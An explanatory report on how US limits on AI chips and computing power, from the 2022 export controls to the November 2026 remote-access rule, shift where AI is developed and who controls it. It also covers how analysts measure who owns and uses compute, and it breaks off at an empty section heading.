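# How limits on AI computing power change where AI is developed and who controls it

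## What compute restrictions are and how their side effects arise

A compute restriction is a government rule that limits who may buy, rent or use large amounts of the computing power behind artificial intelligence (AI). The best-known examples are the controls that the United States has placed on sales of advanced chips to China since October 2022. US officials defend them on national security grounds, citing chiefly the use of AI by China's armed forces. Some researchers and companies have proposed restrictions for safety reasons instead. Under these proposals, a government would license the largest AI projects in its own country, whoever runs them.

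Both kinds of rule have consequences beyond the loss of access they impose. A company that cannot buy the chips it wants will look for other chips, rent capacity abroad, make do with less or give up, and each choice moves business and influence to somebody else. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, record the complaints that followed the first US controls. Some commentators feared the controls would speed up the growth of China's own chip industry. Opponents of domestic licensing warned that it could create barriers to competition and lead regulators to serve the firms they regulate.

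### Computing power as an input to AI

"Compute" means the computing power that developers use to train and run AI systems. Much of it comes from graphics processing units (GPUs), chips first built to draw images for games. In *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026) explain that GPUs suit AI better than ordinary processors do because the core of an AI model's work is multiplying large tables of numbers, and a GPU can do many simple calculations at once. Developers connect thousands of these chips in data centres, which need industrial amounts of power and cooling. Sastry and colleagues calculate that one Amazon system with 20,000 H100s, an Nvidia chip from the generation released in 2022, would draw more than 25 megawatts, not counting cooling.

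Developers build a model by training it. Computers process a vast body of data and adjust the model's internal numbers, called parameters, until its output improves. Analysts measure the size of a training run in FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations it performs. Inference is the use of the finished model, such as to answer a question. One training run takes far more compute than one answer, but popular services give so many answers that inference uses most of the total. Sastry and colleagues cite company estimates that put inference's share at 90 percent at Amazon's cloud business and at 60 percent of Google's machine-learning energy use between 2019 and 2021. Those figures are old, but the difference between training and inference still matters for policy. A state that loses chips loses capacity both to build models and to serve customers, whereas a limit on training runs does not affect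 its capacity to serve customers.

A 2023 US reporting rule set a threshold of 10²⁶ operations for a training run. An H100 chip can perform roughly 10¹⁵ sixteen-bit operations a second at its peak. If a developer gets 40 percent of that peak, 20,000 H100s perform 8 × 10¹⁸ operations a second and need about 145 days to reach the threshold. Few organisations can dedicate that many chips to one training run for that long.

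Because data centres hold a mixture of chips, analysts convert them into a common unit, the H100-equivalent. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* divides a chip's peak speed in 8-bit operations by that of an H100, so 10,000 chips at half the speed count as 5,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI estimated in January 2026 that AI chips sold so far totalled more than 15 million H100-equivalents, which would need over 10 gigawatts of power, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026). The unit is useful but crude because it leaves out memory. Del Sozzo and colleagues find that the 16-bit speed of Nvidia's data-centre chips doubled every 1.43 years, while the size and bandwidth of their memory took more than three years to double. Two stocks of chips with the same H100-equivalent total can therefore differ considerably in what they can do.

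### Why governments restrict chips rather than ideas

Computing power is easier to restrict than the data, algorithms and skilled people that developers also need, though a government could in principle try to ration any of these. Published data and algorithms cost almost nothing to copy, and one person's use of them doesn't prevent anyone else's. In the 1970s, the US government tried and failed to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm. Talent is hard to measure, and civil liberties rightly limit what a state can do to control it. Large clusters of chips are hard to hide and easy to count. Each chip is in one place and does one job at a time, and whoever holds it can shut others out by cutting the connection.

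Very few firms can make the best chips, so a government that wants to restrict access to them has only a few companies to control. Sastry and colleagues report that in 2020 the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC had about 90 percent of the contract market for the most advanced chips and Samsung had the rest. TSMC depends on extreme-ultraviolet machines built by a single Dutch company, ASML, and Nvidia had over 90 percent of the market for data-centre GPUs. These market shares are several years old. Del Sozzo and colleagues find that AMD and Intel have since narrowed Nvidia's lead in performance, but not by enough to threaten its dominance.

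The argument has limits that matter for side effects. Satellite images can show where a data centre is but not what its computers are working on, so a regulator needs the owner to report that. Better algorithms reduce the compute a developer needs for a given result. A trained model is a file that people can copy, so a country short of chips can still run models that others have trained and published. Supply is concentrated today, but restrictions give buyers a reason to change that.

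### Four kinds of restriction

Controls on **chip exports** require a seller to get a licence before it ships chips above a certain performance to certain destinations. How strict the controls are then depends largely on how officials treat the applications. On 13 January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the office in the US Commerce Department that writes export rules, moved Nvidia's H200 chip from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review for China. The H200 is about six times as powerful as the H20, previously the best chip that Chinese firms could legally buy, according to *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (Tang and Tran, 2026). Total shipments to China may not exceed half of the equivalent shipments to US users. Del Sozzo and colleagues calculate that the recent loosening of the rules reduces the performance gap between controlled and uncontrolled chips from 23.6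 times to 3.54 times.

Controls on **chipmaking equipment** are meant to limit a country's future supply of computers by stopping it from building replacements. They don't affect the computers it already has. In December 2024 BIS widened these controls, adding eight entries to its control list and revising eight others. The entries cover manufacturing equipment, related software and high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside the processor in a leading AI chip (Covington, *U.S. Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing*, 2024). Such controls take time to have an effect, and buyers use that time to prepare. Sastry and colleagues mention reports that China stockpiled equipment and materials ahead of expected rules.

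Controls on **remote access** concern customers who use chips in somebody else's data centre over a network, without owning or importing them. BIS long held that selling computing capacity was a service outside its export rules, because the provider ships nothing to the user. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) describes the rule of November 2026 as a significant exception to that position. The rule requires licences where overseas data centres supply significant capacity to Chinese companies.

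Limits on **large training runs at home** apply to a country's own developers. A licensing scheme would require them to get permission before using more than a set amount of compute. The United States has required only reporting. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 told companies to notify the government of runs above 10²⁶ operations, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences, and to share the results of safety tests.

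### The main US measures, October 2022 to November 2026

- 7 October 2022: BIS restricted sales to China of leading AI chips and of the equipment and software for making advanced chips.
- 17 October 2023: BIS extended the chip controls to more products and countries and revised the equipment controls.
- 30 October 2023: Executive Order 14110 introduced reporting of very large training runs; President Trump revoked it in January 2025.
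- 2 December 2024: BIS added high-bandwidth memory and further equipment, and claimed authority over more foreign-made goods.
- 15 January 2025: BIS published the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme for advanced chips.
- 16 January 2025: BIS published new checks on customers for the firms that manufacture and package advanced chips.
- May 2025: BIS announced that it would rescind the AI Diffusion Rule, which it had never enforced.
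- 30 September 2025: BIS extended its blacklists to firms that blacklisted entities own by half or more, then suspended this Affiliates Rule in November.
- 13 January 2026: BIS opened the way for licensed sales of the H200 to China.
- 19 November 2026: BIS's rule on remote access took effect and formally removed the AI Diffusion Rule.

Several of these steps responded to how companies had adapted to earlier ones. The October 2023 package closed loopholes in the 2022 controls, as Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips* (2023) reported. BIS wrote the Affiliates Rule because it was concerned that blacklisted firms were trading through subsidiaries. The rule's suspension, which now runs to 10 January 2027, follows the schedule of US–China trade talks, according to Cassidy Levy Kent's *BIS Extends Suspension Of Affiliates Rule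 Until January 2027* (2026). The measures of May 2025 and January 2026 loosened the controls, so the regime has not tightened steadily. A claim about the effects of "the export controls" therefore means little unless it specifies which months it covers.

### From lost access to shifts in power

The first-order effect of a restriction is that buyers don't get chips they would otherwise have received. Second-order effects come from how people respond to that loss, such as the buyers themselves, their competitors, their suppliers and governments. China, for example, responded to the US controls with its own export controls on raw materials for chipmaking.

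The growth of chip rental outside China is a real example of a side effect. In October 2023 BIS barred exports of advanced chips to third countries if the chips were "for an entity" headquartered in China. The text did not expressly cover an entity that only rented them. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) recounts how demand then fell in China and rose in neighbouring countries, where companies built data centres to sell computing time to Chinese customers. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand were regularly among the ten largest importers of AI chips. Import rankings alone do not show how much of this capacity Chinese firms rented, how much served local customers, or how many of the chips were later smuggled into China. But demand clearly shifted to these countries, and the shift created the rental trade that BIS set out to restrict three years later.

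In most cases, restrictions make compute more expensive for the buyers who lose access. They may also make it cheaper or quicker for others to obtain, because manufacturers cannot expand output quickly and the chips that one country does not receive go elsewhere. BIS used similar reasoning when it required applicants for H200 licences to certify that sales to China would not materially delay US orders.

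Buyers who face higher prices can switch to other chips, such as those from a domestic maker like Huawei. They can also move their computing to another country, use better algorithms to reduce the computing they need, or stop trying to build the largest models. These options are substitutes for one another. Tang and Tran expect Chinese demand for rented US compute to fall if H200s become plentiful, and tighter limits on renting to push firms back towards buying hardware, including smuggled hardware. This is a working group's reasoning, not a measurement, but it supports analysing all the channels together.

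Market shares and political control shift last. Domestic chipmakers earn more when developers switch to their chips, as do data-centre owners abroad when developers move their computing there. Scarcity also gives officials more control over who gets chips. Tang and Tran cite reports that Beijing approves imports of foreign chips selectively and in some cases ties approval to minimum purchases of domestic ones.

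Efforts to stop developers from working around a restriction can also have side effects. Suppose a regulator monitors any cloud customer above a certain size, and a developer splits one job across ten clusters. The regulator may then have to set its threshold ten times lower, which would bring universities and start-ups under closer surveillance. Some members of Tang and Tran's working group thought this danger was modest because ordinary research uses orders of magnitude less compute than the largest training runs.

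### What to judge, and against what

Five outcomes matter most. Power among states is how much AI capability each country can use relative to others. Power among firms is how far a few companies dominate the market. State control is how much a developer's access to compute depends on government licensing, allocation or ownership. Openness is developers' willingness to publish their models and methods. Growth covers sales, investment and productivity in the wider economy.

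All five were changing before October 2022 and would have kept changing without controls. The effect of a restriction is therefore the difference between what happened and what would have happened without it (the counterfactual), so comparing before with after will usually give the wrong answer. In the data that Sastry and colleagues use, training compute for notable models doubled about every six months between 2010 and early 2023. At that rate, a training run grows sixteenfold in two years. A country whose largest run only quadrupled over the same period would seem to be doing well in a before-and-after chart even as it fell far behind.

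Each of the other outcomes has its own trend that an analyst could mistake for an effect of the restrictions. Amazon, Microsoft and Google already dominated cloud computing outside China. The Chinese government was working towards self-sufficiency in chips long before the US controls, so not every Chinese state subsidy is a response to them. OpenAI revealed much less about how it built GPT-4 in 2023 than it had about GPT-2 in 2019, though no export control required it to withhold those details. During a boom, a chipmaker can lose a large market and still report record sales.

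A restriction can reduce a country's power among states while increasing state control and concentration among its developers, as an invented example shows. Ten developers in a restricted country bought 100,000 H100-equivalents last year, 10,000 each, while the rest of the world bought 400,000. A restriction cuts the country's supply to 50,000 this year, and purchases elsewhere stay the same. The government takes over distribution and gives 20,000 to each of two favoured firms, leaving the other eight with 1,250 each. The country's share of the world's new chips falls from 20 percent to 11 percent, so it loses power among states. State control increases because a ministry now allocates the chips, whereas last year developers bought what they could afford. The Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which measures concentration by adding up the squares of the firms' percentage shares, rises from 1,000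 to 3,250. The two favoured firms each get twice as many new chips as last year, although the national supply has halved.

Without the restriction, the country would have bought 150,000 chips this year, and the ministry already planned to steer half of them to the same two firms. The restriction has therefore reduced the country's purchases by 100,000 chips, although they fell by only 50,000 from last year. The index would have reached about 1,560 anyway, so the restriction accounts for about 1,690 points of its 2,250-point rise. The two favoured firms each received more chips than last year, but 17,500 fewer than the 37,500 they would have received without the restriction.

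## Whom a restriction binds and whom it exempts

Two rules that both limit China's access to AI chips can have opposite side effects depending on their wording, with one sending business to American cloud companies and the other to data centres inside China. Anyone assessing a restriction needs to know which items it covers, the quantity at which it begins to apply, whether it depends on where the chips are or where the customer is headquartered, who is exempt, and who must check compliance.

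The US rule on remote access, which BIS released on 16 November 2026, took effect on 19 November. Its two main licence requirements work on different principles.

### Two licences in one rule

The data-centre licence applies worldwide. National Law Review (2026) explains that a supplier needs the licence when it knows that advanced chips, or servers containing them, are going to a data centre that gives certain companies access to more than 12,000,000 "aggregate TPP", a measure of computing power. These are companies headquartered in Macau or in a state under a US arms embargo. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) lists 24 such states, including China, Russia and Iran. The headquarters of the ultimate parent also counts, so the rule treats a Beijing company's Singapore subsidiary as Chinese.

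The destination licence applies to advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whatever the buyer plans to do with them. BIS considers these countries more likely than others to let chips leak to prohibited users. Buyers headquartered in the United States are exempt if the supplier sends BIS a monthly report on each shipment.

The table applies both requirements to a supplier that ships 4,000 Nvidia H100s to each of six invented data centres.

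| Data centre | Customers | Destination licence? | Data-centre licence? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malaysian-owned, in Malaysia | Local firms only | Yes | No |
| US-owned, in Malaysia | Local firms only | No, monthly report | No |
| US-owned, in Malaysia | Chinese firm rents 1,000 chips | No, monthly report | Yes |
| German-owned, in Germany | Chinese firm's Singapore subsidiary rents 1,000 chips | No | Yes |
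| German-owned, in Germany | The same subsidiary rents 500 chips | No | No |
| Malaysian-owned, in Malaysia | Chinese retailer rents 1,000 chips, only for product recommendations | Yes | No, if the supplier reports it |

In the first row, the Malaysian company's supplier needs a licence even though the company has no Chinese customers, while a neighbouring American competitor can take delivery without one. But the data-centre licence has no exception for US operators, as WilmerHale point out, and they have business to lose. In January 2025, the chip analyst Dylan Patel named ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, as a top customer of Oracle and Google in ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION*. The rule therefore helps American operators compete for local customers in five countries but makes it harder for them to keep large Chinese customers anywhere.

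Press accounts can also get the geography wrong. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) describes the new limits as applying to data centres in countries under US arms embargoes. Most of the data centres BIS had in mind are in other countries but serve customers from the embargoed ones. An analyst relying on the article's description would look for effects in Iran and Cuba and miss those in Malaysia.

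The effect of a licence requirement varies by country. According to A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026), officials presume they will approve shipments to the United Arab Emirates and refuse most shipments to Chinese companies. For the five added countries, they decide case by case, considering each country's own export controls and how well it cooperates with BIS. Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026) counts about 45 countries to which suppliers now need a licence for advanced chips. That count includes both the Emirates and China, so it is a poor measure of how many countries have lost access.

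The advantage for American operators may be deliberate. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told lawmakers that allies could buy AI chips provided "an approved American data centre operator" ran them, according to Bangkok Post's *US plans AI chip curbs on Malaysia, Thailand over China concerns*. But he said this 17 months before the rule came out, and BIS has said that the Treasury and the National Security Council directed the drafting. His remark is evidence of what he wanted, but only weak evidence of why the rule includes the exemption.

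The rule also requires manufacturers to get a licence before handing over certain advanced chips, unless the chof designer has "approved" or "authorized" status. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) warns that designers cannot become authorised unless they are based in Taiwan or one of two groups of favoured countries. This excludes designers in Israel, who face immediate disruption unless they already have approved status. The rule is aimed at Chinese tenants of foreign data centres, but it could therefore also hold back an Israeli start-up that wants to compete with Nvidia.

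### What 12,000,000 TPP amounts to

A chip's total processing performance (TPP) is the number of operations it can do per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of those operations. An H100 does about 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so its TPP is 989 × 16, or about 15,800. A customer therefore exceeds the limit of 12,000,000 with the 759th H100. If each chip had twice the TPP, about half as many would reach the limit. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) cites a similar TechCrunch estimate of about 750 H100s or H200s.

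By the standards of current AI development, 758 chips is a very small number. It is less than 1 percent of the 100,000 H200s in the cluster that Elon Musk's company xAI set up in 2024, according to Tom's Hardware's *More than 50% of Nvidia’s data center revenue comes from three customers* (2025). Running at 40 percent of peak speed, 758 H100s would need more than ten years to perform 10²⁶ operations, the size of training run that the US government once required companies to report.

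The low threshold matters because the limit applies to access to chips, whatever the customer does with them. BIS presents the rule as a way to stop Chinese companies from training advanced models, but a Chinese company that rents 1,000 chips in Frankfurt to answer European customers' questions with a finished model also exceeds the limit. So the rule is likely to affect Chinese companies' sales abroad as well as their research.

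It is less clear how BIS will add up the chips. WilmerHale write that BIS counts the access that restricted companies receive at a data centre, which suggests a single total for all of them. Katten advise operators to track the computing power they allocate to each customer group. If each company has its own limit, a data centre could rent 700 H100s to each of ten Chinese start-ups without a licence, but if BIS adds the companies' chips together, the second start-up would take the data centre over the limit. Splitting one customer's chips between several sites doesn't avoid the limit under either reading, because data centres that share workloads count as one.

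### Recommendation systems and the 90-day deadline

Chinese companies may rent any amount of computing power without the data-centre licence for a "commercial recommender system", which ranks, filters or suggests products and content, if the supplier reports the arrangement to BIS. The exclusion doesn't cover any system that generates text, images, audio, video or software. So a company such as ByteDance could in principle keep renting chips abroad to choose which videos people see, but would need a licence to rent the same chips for a chatbot. This favours Chinese companies that already run large shops and social networks over those that only build AI models.

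The duration of the exclusion is uncertain. Katten noticed that the preamble to the rule requires operators serving recommender systems to have a licence after 90 days, although the regulation itself exempts them. The firm advises clients to confirm that the exclusion is available before relying on it.

Data centres that already supply large amounts of computing power to restricted companies have 90 days from 19 November, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. Applying by then may not be enough, because they must have the licence by that date. According to Legal 500, the rule leaves open what happens to a data centre that applies in time and hears nothing, and which factors officials will weigh. WilmerHale says that BIS has not identified which existing prohibition these licences would lift, and that it is unclear whether the agency has the legal authority for every part of the rule. A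 bill to give the agency clearer powers, the Remote Access Security Act, has not become law.

An operator that might not have a licence in February cannot safely promise capacity for March, so some Chinese customers could lose service before BIS has refused any applications. Uncertainty will therefore cause some of the effects seen in the first few months, and these could fade once BIS starts issuing decisions.

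### Why checking favours large operators

BIS has given much of the enforcement work to companies. A supplier must obtain records showing how a foreign data centre checks its customers, including who directly or indirectly owns or controls them. If the data centre cannot or will not provide this information, the law presumes that the supplier knew of a violation. Holland & Knight note that the supplier must also consider whom those customers serve. A data centre may need a licence if it rents to a company that is outside the embargoed states but trains models for a Chinese company or supplies models to one.

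The duty continues after delivery. If a data centre later begins to supply a restricted company above the threshold, that change counts as a transfer and needs permission from BIS, even if the current operator had no part in importing the chips. Katten advises operators to include resale bans and audit rights in their contracts, and lenders to add export-control checks before financing a project.

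Many compliance tasks cost about the same whether an operator has 1,000 chips or 100,000. Suppose lawyers, ownership searches and monitoring software cost $2 million a year. That comes to $2,000 per chip for the smaller operator and $20 per chip for the larger one. If a chip earns $2 an hour and is busy 70 percent of the time, it brings in about $12,000 a year, so the smaller operator spends 16 percent of its revenue on compliance and the larger one spends 0.16 percent. These figures are invented, and real costs could be much lower, but the smaller operator's percentage would still be 100 times the larger one's if both paid the same amount.

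Some costs, however, rise with the number of customers an operator must check. A large cloud company has many, and some of them resell capacity to others. An operator with three well-known tenants may need only a few days' work. An operator with fewer than 759 H100s cannot exceed the threshold unless it shares workloads with other sites. The operators under most pressure are probably those with a few thousand chips and a mixture of foreign customers, because they need a licence but are too small to employ a department of export lawyers.

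### The AI Diffusion Rule rationed chips by country

The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, a worldwide licensing scheme from the last days of the Biden administration, divided countries into three tiers. According to Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025), 18 US partners, among them Japan, Germany and the United Kingdom, could receive chips under a broad exception. China and the other arms-embargoed states faced a presumption of denial. Every other country, including India, Israel and Poland, went into the middle tier, where BIS would approve licences up to a national cap. (The rule also controlled the parameters of the most advanced unpublished models.)

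Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* gives the cap as 790 million TPP for each middle-tier country, or about 50,000 H100s. A government could double its country's cap by reaching an agreement with the United States. India, with more than a billion people, would have had the same basic allowance as Iceland.

The caps did not apply equally to all companies. A cloud company from the United States or a partner country could apply for a single authorisation to build data centres almost anywhere. It would have to keep at least 75 percent of its controlled chips in the United States and partner countries, and could put no more than 7 percent in any one middle-tier country. Because this limit was a percentage, a company with more chips could install more of them in each country. A company with the equivalent of a million H100s could put the equivalent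 of 70,000 in one middle-tier country, which is more than the basic cap for the entire country.

Companies based in the middle tier had two ways to get large numbers of chips. Hughes Hubbard & Reed's *Navigating New US AI Controls* (2025) calculates that a company with its own authorisation could obtain more than six times its country's cap. To qualify, it had to overhaul its compliance programme and reconsider its business with embargoed states. A company without authorisation had to race other importers for a share of the country's cap. This design would have favoured the largest American operators and perhaps one approved company in each middle-tier country. Smaller buyers could each import 26,900,000 TPP a year, or about 1,700 H100s, under a separate allowance.

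WilmerHale concludes that more companies will probably exceed the new threshold because it is less than half as large as this allowance. The comparison needs some care because the old allowance counted the chips that any buyer imported in a year, while the 2026 threshold counts only those that restricted companies can use. A Polish university buying 2,000 H100s for its own researchers would have exceeded the old allowance, but under the new rule its supplier needs no licence.

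SIA (2025), the trade association of the US semiconductor industry, objected strongly that the Diffusion Rule imposed quotas on mainstream products regardless of how buyers used them or how large their clusters were. SIA's members sell the chips, so they had an interest in making this complaint. But the complaint about scope is accurate, since a worldwide licensing system makes every buyer show that it qualifies for an exception.

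BIS dropped the AI Diffusion Rule in May 2025, the month companies would have had to start complying, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* (2025). Any effect the rule had must have come from companies changing their plans in anticipation, chiefly between January and May 2025, so its caps cannot explain a chip shortage in 2026.

In guidance of 31 May 2026, BIS (2026) told exporters that the 2023 licence requirement for Chinese-owned companies outside China still applied, despite the announcement that the Diffusion Rule would be withdrawn. The rule had only moved this requirement to another part of the regulations, according to Hogan Lovells' *BIS's new enforcement guidance clarifies license requirement* (2026).

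### The H200 licences favour buyers inside China

The January 2026 policy on Nvidia's H200, by contrast, allows exports from the United States to China, subject to case-by-case review. It covers chips with a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second, which include the H200 and AMD's MI325X. The H200 has about the same TPP as the H100, and a chip a third faster would exceed the limit.

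Officials still presume they should deny a licence if the chips are coming from a third country, or if a Chinese company wants them for a site outside China, according to the Federal Register (2026). ByteDance may therefore have a better chance of getting a licence for H200s in Beijing than for the same chips in Johor, Malaysia. The remote-access rule also makes it harder for the company to rent chips abroad. Both policies encourage Chinese companies to do their computing at home, where Beijing can decide who may import foreign chips.

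PolicyRisk's *Nvidia Chips Get Green Light for China with Strings Attached* reports that the certifications that protect American customers cover US chip supply, the use of manufacturing capacity, and delays to US orders. The White House also collects a 25 percent fee on each chip, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia stops AI GPU shipments to Southeast Asia*. The fee takes the same share of every sale, but a Chinese company with large profits from shopping or advertising can afford it more easily than a start-up that depends on investors' money.

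Case-by-case licensing also makes it hard to predict from a rule's text who will get chips. Anyone could have looked up a country's cap under the Diffusion Rule, but under the H200 policy two similar buyers may get different answers, and a change in trade talks could alter both. The published rule shows which applications officials may approve. Finding out who has gained requires the number of licences granted, the buyers' names and the number of chips delivered.

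### Sellers can go further than the law

Nvidia appears to have started limiting its customers' Chinese business before BIS released the remote-access rule. In early November 2026 the Financial Times reported that Nvidia had told cloud providers to sell at least 51 percent of their services to non-Chinese customers. According to Yeni Şafak's *Nvidia orders partners to cut China exposure*, the report relied on five unnamed people, and Nvidia neither confirmed nor denied it. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tells data center operators to limit business from Chinese customers* adds that the condition applied worldwide but only to new contracts, and that sales staff passed it on without any official document.

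Accounts differ on what the 51 percent measures. Udinmwen (2026), in *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits*, describes it as a share of revenue, while CNBC later reported a limit on the share of chips rented to Chinese companies. If a provider rents 60 of its 100 chips to Chinese customers at $1.50 an hour and the other 40 to Europeans at $2.50, its Chinese customers use 60 percent of the chips but bring in only 47 percent of the revenue. The provider would pass a test based on revenue but fail one based on chips.

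The law also has a 50 percent threshold. In the November rule, BIS stated that its older controls already applied where a restricted company was the main remote user of a data centre, with more than half of the computing power. Nvidia may have been trying to stay within that threshold, though nobody has confirmed this.

Some sellers went much further after the rule came out. Singh's *Nvidia chip sellers warn neoclouds against serving Chinese firms* relays a CNBC report that they told neoclouds, companies that specialise in renting out AI chips, to drop all Chinese customers if they wanted to keep buying. The law lets a data centre rent up to 758 H100s to a Chinese company without a data-centre licence, and more with one, but a neocloud whose seller insists on this condition can't rent any without losing that seller.

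Nvidia told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping servers to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia, according to three people cited in CNA's *Nvidia halts chip shipments to Southeast Asia*. The rule required licences for shipments to these countries but did not ban them. It was unclear whether the halt was temporary. One cloud executive complained that nobody knew how to apply for the licence that existing data centres needed.

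Such caution makes commercial sense when chips are scarce. Suppose a distributor would earn $5 million from selling to a neocloud with a few Chinese tenants and $4.8 million from selling the same chips to another buyer. Refusing the neocloud costs only $200,000. If there is a 1 percent chance that the sale leads to a $50 million penalty, the expected cost of selling is $500,000, so the distributor refuses, even if it thinks the sale is almost certainly legal. If no other buyer were waiting, refusing would cost the full $5 million, and the distributor would have good reason to check the tenants or apply for a licence.

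CNBC's sources said that sellers were already looking for new buyers for chips meant for data centres with Chinese tenants. If new buyers are easy to find, over-compliance could last as long as the chip shortage, but it could shrink quickly if supply improves or BIS publishes clear guidance. The reports date from the first weeks of the rule and rely on unnamed people, so they are better evidence of sellers' first reactions than of a settled policy.

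Some of the fall in Chinese rentals would be due to sellers' own conditions, and raising the 12,000,000 TPP threshold would not necessarily reverse that part. An analyst who compared the legal text with the fall would probably attribute all of it to the threshold. Separating the two effects requires evidence on contracts for fewer than 758 chips. The law did not restrict those contracts outside the five added countries, so if they disappear there too, the most likely cause is the sellers' caution.

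## Measuring who already holds computing power

To measure how far a restriction has shifted computing power, an analyst has to know who had it beforehand. A good baseline has several measurements in the same unit, so that it shows the trend as well as the level. The last should predate the first rumours of the restriction, because buyers stockpile chips when they expect one. The analyst also has to decide what "having" computing power means. OpenAI, for example, trains its models on chips that Nvidia designs, TSMC manufactures, and Microsoft or another cloud company owns.

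### Making, owning, hosting and using chips

Analysts can measure a country's computing power by who makes the chips, who owns them, where they are, or who uses them. A country's rank depends heavily on which measure they choose. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, puts Taiwan's share of the most advanced chip fabrication at 92 percent, but American companies own most of the finished AI chips.

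Researchers at the University of Oxford counted 132 hubs where large cloud companies offer AI computing. ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty* gives their figures by location, and The Decoder's *African and South American countries are almost entirely excluded from global AI* gives them by operator.

| | Hubs on its territory | Hubs its companies run |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 26 | 87 |
| China | 22 | 39 |
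| European Union | 27 | 6 (all of Europe) |

The European Union ranks first when hubs are counted by location and last when they are counted by operator. These counts treat a hub with a hundred chips the same as one with a hundred thousand. OECD's *The geography of AI compute* describes a similar method and acknowledges that the method shows which chips a location offers but not how many.

The ranking by location changes completely when it accounts for size. Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025) collected data on about 500 large AI systems for *Trends in AI Supercomputers* and found that the United States had 75 percent of the systems' total performance and China had 15 percent. Their data cover only 10 to 20 percent of the world's capacity, but they believe the overall distribution is representative.

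American companies also run much of the computing power in other countries. In *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?*, Richardson, Yi and colleagues (2025) used public sources to identify 775 data-centre projects outside the United States. US companies ran 18 percent of the projects, but these accounted for 48 percent of the total investment. The researchers could not identify the operator for another 36 percent of the investment, so the American share could be anywhere from 48 to 84 percent. Some of the projects were still planned, and investment is only a rough guide to computing power.

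Confusing who owns data centres with where they are can distort the figures for a whole country. Analysts expect the American hyperscalers, the few companies with very large fleets of data centres, to make $794 billion of capital investments in 2026. Commentators often cite this figure as US spending on AI, but the hyperscalers will spend a good part of the money abroad, and not all of it is for AI. Goldman Sachs estimates that only $581 billion of AI investment will take place in the United States, according to Financial Express' *Goldman Sachs pegs global AI investment at $1 trillion in 2026*.

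Companies' positions change just as much. The table gives estimates in H100-equivalents from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer*, *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* and *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (all 2026).

| Company | Owned, end of 2025 | Used for frontier AI, December 2025 | 90% interval for use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | about 5 million | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 |
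| Meta | about 2.3 million | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 |
| OpenAI | very little | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 |
| Anthropic | very little | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | most of what it uses | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 |

Google is the world's largest owner of AI computing power, but its AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, may have had less of it available than OpenAI. About half of Google's machine-learning capacity goes to its cloud business, and recommendation systems use part of the rest. The uncertainty ranges for OpenAI and DeepMind overlap too much to be sure which had more.

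An analyst who wants to know what a developer could build should look at the computing power the developer uses. Who owns that computing power matters more for knowing who could refuse the developer service, and where it is located matters more for knowing which government's police could enter the building.

### How Epoch AI arrives at its estimates

Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 percent of the world's AI computing power in the fourth quarter of 2025, up from 63 percent in the first quarter of 2024. Chinese companies together owned just over 5 percent.

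Epoch AI's *Methodology* uses sales data to estimate who owns AI chips. The researchers estimate how many chips each designer has sold from its reported revenue and average prices, then divide the chips among buyers. Nvidia discloses that its largest cloud customers account for about half of its data-centre revenue, but it doesn't publish each customer's share, so the researchers use financial analysts' estimates, which put Microsoft at about 19 percent of Nvidia's total revenue through 2024. Data centres accounted for about 88 percent of that total, which makes Microsoft's share of data-centre revenue a little over 21 percent.

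The researchers then compare the result with what each company spent. If Meta's share of Nvidia's data-centre sales had stayed at 11 percent in 2025, Nvidia chips would have made up a shrinking part of Meta's capital spending during an AI boom. The researchers consider this unlikely, so they raise their estimate of the share to about 13 percent. They assign Google's and Amazon's own chips to the companies that designed them, and all of Huawei's chips to Chinese customers. The combined figure for the five hyperscalers is probably more reliable than the split between them, because Nvidia's disclosures limit how far the total can be wrong.

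Estimates of how much computing power each developer uses rest on different evidence. OpenAI has disclosed that its data centres had 1.9 gigawatts of power at the end of 2025, up from 0.6 a year earlier, and Epoch AI converts this into a number of chips by assuming a mixture of chip models. For DeepMind and Meta, the researchers must guess how a parent company divides its chips, so the intervals for those estimates are wide. The OpenAI figure leaves out the chips on which Microsoft runs OpenAI's models for its own customers, which might add about 25 percent.

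These estimates change as the researchers improve them. An earlier post by Epoch AI put the five hyperscalers' share at about 60 percent at the start of 2024 and about two-thirds more recently. Combining the starting figure from that post with the final figure from the later series would give a rise of 11 percentage points, while the later series alone shows a rise of eight.

### What the estimates leave out

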